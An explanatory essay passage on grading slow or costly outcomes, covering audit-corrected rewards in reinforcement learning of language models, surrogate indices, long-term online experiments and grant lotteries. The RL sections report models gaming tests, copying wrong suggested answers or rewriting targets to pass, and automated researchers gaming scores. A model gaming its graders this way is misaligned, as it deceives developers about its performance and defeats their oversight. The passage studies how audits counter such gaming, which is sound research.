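Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, not just an average. Suppose the cheap score for an answer is *c*, an expert would give it *e*, and the expert audits each answer with probability *p*. The developer can set the reward as follows:

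- **Audited answer:** *c* + (*e* − *c*)/*p*
- **Unaudited answer:** *c*

The average reward is *p*[*c* + (*e* − *c*)/*p*] + (1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to *e*, the grade the expert would have given. This holds however bad the cheap grader is.

The drawback is that the reward becomes noisier. An audited reward differs from *e* by (*e* − *c*)(1 − *p*)/*p*, and an unaudited one by *e* − *c*. Weighting the squared differences by their probabilities gives an added variance of (*e* − *c*)²(1 − *p*)/*p*. This is zero when the two graders agree, but it is 9 when they differ by 1 and *p* is 0.1. In that case, an answer that passes the tests but deserves to fail would earn 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1.

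Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a small language model learning arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer that was right only 30 per cent of the time, and the cheap grader gave credit for copying it. A program that knew the right answers played the expert:

| Reward | Answers checked during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap score only | 0 | 31.8 per cent |
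| True score for a random 5 per cent, cheap score for the rest | 1,242 | 32.0 per cent |
| Corrected reward, with 5 per cent audited | 1,288 | 98.1 per cent |
| True scores for a random 5 per cent, scaled up, with no cheap score | 1,288 | 97.5 per cent |
| True score for every answer | 25,600 | 98.2 per cent |

Simply substituting the true score wherever it was available did not work, because a wrong answer copied from the suggestion still kept about 95 per cent of its undeserved credit on average. Dividing by *p* fixes this by making each audit also count for answers that nobody audited.

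The fourth row shows that the model could reach almost the same accuracy without the cheap grader. It learned faster with the corrected reward, averaging 94.9 per cent accuracy over training, against 90.1 per cent without the cheap grader. But building the cheap grader had taken another 4,096 checked answers. When Wang gave the method without a cheap grader about as many checks in total, its average rose to 93.6 per cent. Most of the benefit came from having some true scores and weighting them properly.

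The correction works less well with GRPO, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers game the tests, the other four fail them, and *p* is 0.1. Without audits, each gaming answer has an advantage of +1. With the correction, the average reward for gaming is zero, the same as for failing, so training should no longer favour gaming. Yet the average advantage of a gaming answer is still +0.56. When an audit catches a gaming answer, the reward of −9 greatly increases the group's standard deviation, which shrinks the penalty. It also lowers the group's average, which gives any uncaught gaming answers a positive advantage.

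A developer can leave out the division, but the noise remains. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on number puzzles that a model could pass by rewriting the target number. With 28 per cent of passing answers audited, gaming stayed at 19 per cent when the division was left in and fell below 1 per cent when it was left out. But even without the division, the model was 6 to 12 points less accurate on new puzzles than with a less random method that audited the same share of answers.

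That method audits the groups with the fewest passing answers first, because GRPO reinforces a rare pass most strongly. An answer caught gaming scores below a failing answer by the same margin that a passing answer scores above it. The method is biased, but its accuracy came within about two points of that achieved by checking every passing answer, with 28 per cent of the checks. Choosing which answers to audit was essential. On programming problems, random audits of a third of the passing answers, with the same penalty but no division by *p*, left gaming at 46 to 56 per cent, about the same as with no audits.

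Audits can therefore greatly reduce the time experts spend grading. In the earlier example, one person could audit 5 per cent of the answers in about eight months, instead of taking 13 years to grade them all. But that person would have to keep pace with the training run, so audits are of little use when each check takes months.

Dividing by *p* also amplifies disagreement between experts. If their scores for the same answer vary at random, it adds ten times that variance to the reward when *p* is 0.1. The expert was a reliable program in both Wang's experiment and Li and colleagues'. Li and colleagues did not test an expensive or imperfect expert, and they warn that training would push a model towards the blind spots of an imperfect one.

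### Predicting slow outcomes from early ones

When a result is years away, past records may show which early signs predict it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction, where a cancer trial might rely on a single surrogate endpoint. Their method has three steps:

1. Use past records to estimate how the early measurements predict the slow outcome.
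2. In a new experiment, use the early measurements to predict that outcome for each person.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who received the treatment with the average for those who didn't.

Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In past records, the chance of finishing school was 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. The predicted effect on finishing school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

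Even in a randomised experiment, the method needs two strong assumptions. **Surrogacy** means once we know the early measurements, knowing who received the treatment doesn't help predict the outcome any further. If small classes also taught persistence, which the tests don't measure, the index would miss that benefit. **Comparability** means the early measurements predict the outcome in the same way in the old records and the new experiment.

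Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, the programme raised people's average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set that result aside and tried to predict it from early employment, earnings and welfare payments, using records from three other places to learn how these related to later work:

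| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far | Effect over nine years predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the true result. Assuming that the early effect would last would have overestimated that result by more than 5 points.

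The success is less secure than it looks. Athey and colleagues could see that six quarters were enough because they knew the nine-year result, but an official in 1990 could not have known whether to stop at three. The data also failed the researchers' comparability test, since people in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same early records. The prediction may still have been accurate because a difference that affects both groups equally cancels out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

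One programme can't show how often the method works. *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*, by Bernard, Lee and Wang, applies the same kind of test to nine long-running trials in development economics. Athey and colleagues would like researchers to build a public library of indices that have matched long-term results.

Online companies face the same problem on a shorter timescale. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. Both led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time. But the predictions identified only 65 to 79 per cent of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified launching. Agreement can be high despite such misses when most changes make no clear difference. If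 100 of 1,000 changes deserve a launch and the predictions identify 70 of them, they can still be correct for 97 per cent of the changes.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, is cautiously positive about early results. Participants thought short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. When Facebook removed some of its protections against clickbait for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

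Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest prediction, the early value of the outcome itself. This can be reconciled with the job-training results, because a company deciding whether to launch a change mostly needs to know whether its effect is good or bad. The early data from Riverside correctly showed the direction of the effect and were wrong only about its size.

The assumptions are less likely to hold once people try to raise the early measurements. One workshop participant described a company that finds a link between users' activity at 7 days and at 60 days, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. The notification raises activity on day 7 without making the product more useful, so the old link no longer holds. Job centres paid according to the surrogate index could do something similar by placing people in jobs that last just 18 months.

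An organisation can keep updating its index with newly observed outcomes. It will soon notice people gaming the index if the outcome takes 60 days, but the gaming could continue for most of a decade if the outcome takes nine years. Using an index can reduce delay only where someone has already observed the slow outcome many times, and it can't settle disagreement about which outcome matters.

### Reserving effort for slow work

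A funder can protect slow work by giving it a separate fund, without having to grade it any faster. In the earlier example, repeated reviews left only one slow project for every four fast ones. A separate fund would have preserved the slow projects' share of the money. But someone has to decide how big that fund should be, and Simon's park officials disagreed on that kind of question. The fund's reviewers might also favour whichever slow projects had the earliest results.

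Some companies reserve a small part of their testing for slow outcomes. According to Sigerson and colleagues, large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. At least seven platforms also run some tests of single features for three months or more. In one of these, Facebook sent users only the notifications most relevant to them. The change would have looked like a failure in a two-week test, because users spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more.

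The workshop's participants thought that even a few such tests were often useful enough to justify maintaining two versions of a product and withholding the better one from some users. Their experience is useful, but companies usually save long tests for their most important changes, and nobody at the workshop compared companies that run long tests with companies that don't.

Organisations could also give slow work to a separate team with low-powered incentives, or hide scores from the people doing the work. Direct evidence on separate teams seems scarce. A little evidence on hidden scores comes from Anthropic's automated researchers, whose gaming fell only under a very strict limit on submissions. Hiding scores does less to prevent displacement than to prevent gaming. A team that knows its budget depends on a secret benchmark may still drop work that no benchmark is likely to cover, and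 it loses feedback that would have helped it improve.

### Choosing grants partly by lottery

Some funders limit the influence of grades by using a lottery. The British Academy does this for its Small Research Grants, which offer £10,000 for projects in the humanities and social sciences. Its fellows decide whether each application is good enough, and the Academy then picks at random from those that pass. The Academy wanted a simpler and more transparent system that took up less of its assessors' time.

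A funding lottery could help projects that are slow to produce results, because reviewers would no longer rank the good proposals. Suppose 50 fast and 50 slow projects are all worth funding, and there is money for 20. Reviewers who like quick results might choose 15 fast projects and 5 slow ones, while a lottery would choose about 10 of each. But reviewers can still favour quick results when they decide which proposals are good enough to enter the lottery. If they admit 40 fast projects and 20 slow ones, the lottery will fund only about 7 slow projects.

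Lotteries are therefore most useful when experts can recognise good work but can't agree on, or reliably judge, which of it is best. They don't make results arrive sooner, and if reviewers can pick the best proposals, a lottery makes no use of that ability.

The early results from the British Academy's grant lottery are mostly about who gets the money. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that many more scholars from ethnic minorities have applied for and won grants since the lottery began. By January 2025, the scheme had award holders at 112 institutions. These may be good reasons to keep the lottery, but they don't show whether the winners chose questions that were riskier or took longer to answer.

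New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a similar system since 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues compared shortlisted applicants who won the draw with those who lost. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years and counted their publications, citations and media coverage. Philip Clarke, a co-author, told HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive. Even with groups of equal size, a study this small would probably miss any difference below about 0.6 standard deviations.

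A larger study of the same kind would still compare people with and without grants, not lotteries with ordinary peer review, so it wouldn't show whether lotteries protect slow work. It would also need to follow people for longer and look at what they studied. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries*, a guide for research organisations, says the effects of lotteries remain largely unknown. A funder could learn more by randomly assigning grant rounds to either a lottery or ranking, then comparing the expected length of the winning projects.

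### When experts share a mistake

Suppose that 10 of the 32 programs experts accepted in the first example have a security flaw that no expert knows to look for. The corrected estimate is still 34 per cent, but the true figure is about 24 per cent. Having experts check all 1,000 programs would remove the sampling error, but the estimate would still be too high. Training would still reward programs with the flaw even if experts audited every answer.

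If attackers later exploited the flaw, the company could retrain its experts and look for early signs of similar problems. As Griffin argues, waiting for such a failure could be too dangerous with a powerful AI system. A funder could still reserve money for people to study whether such a system is safe, but would have no reliable way to tell which of them was right.
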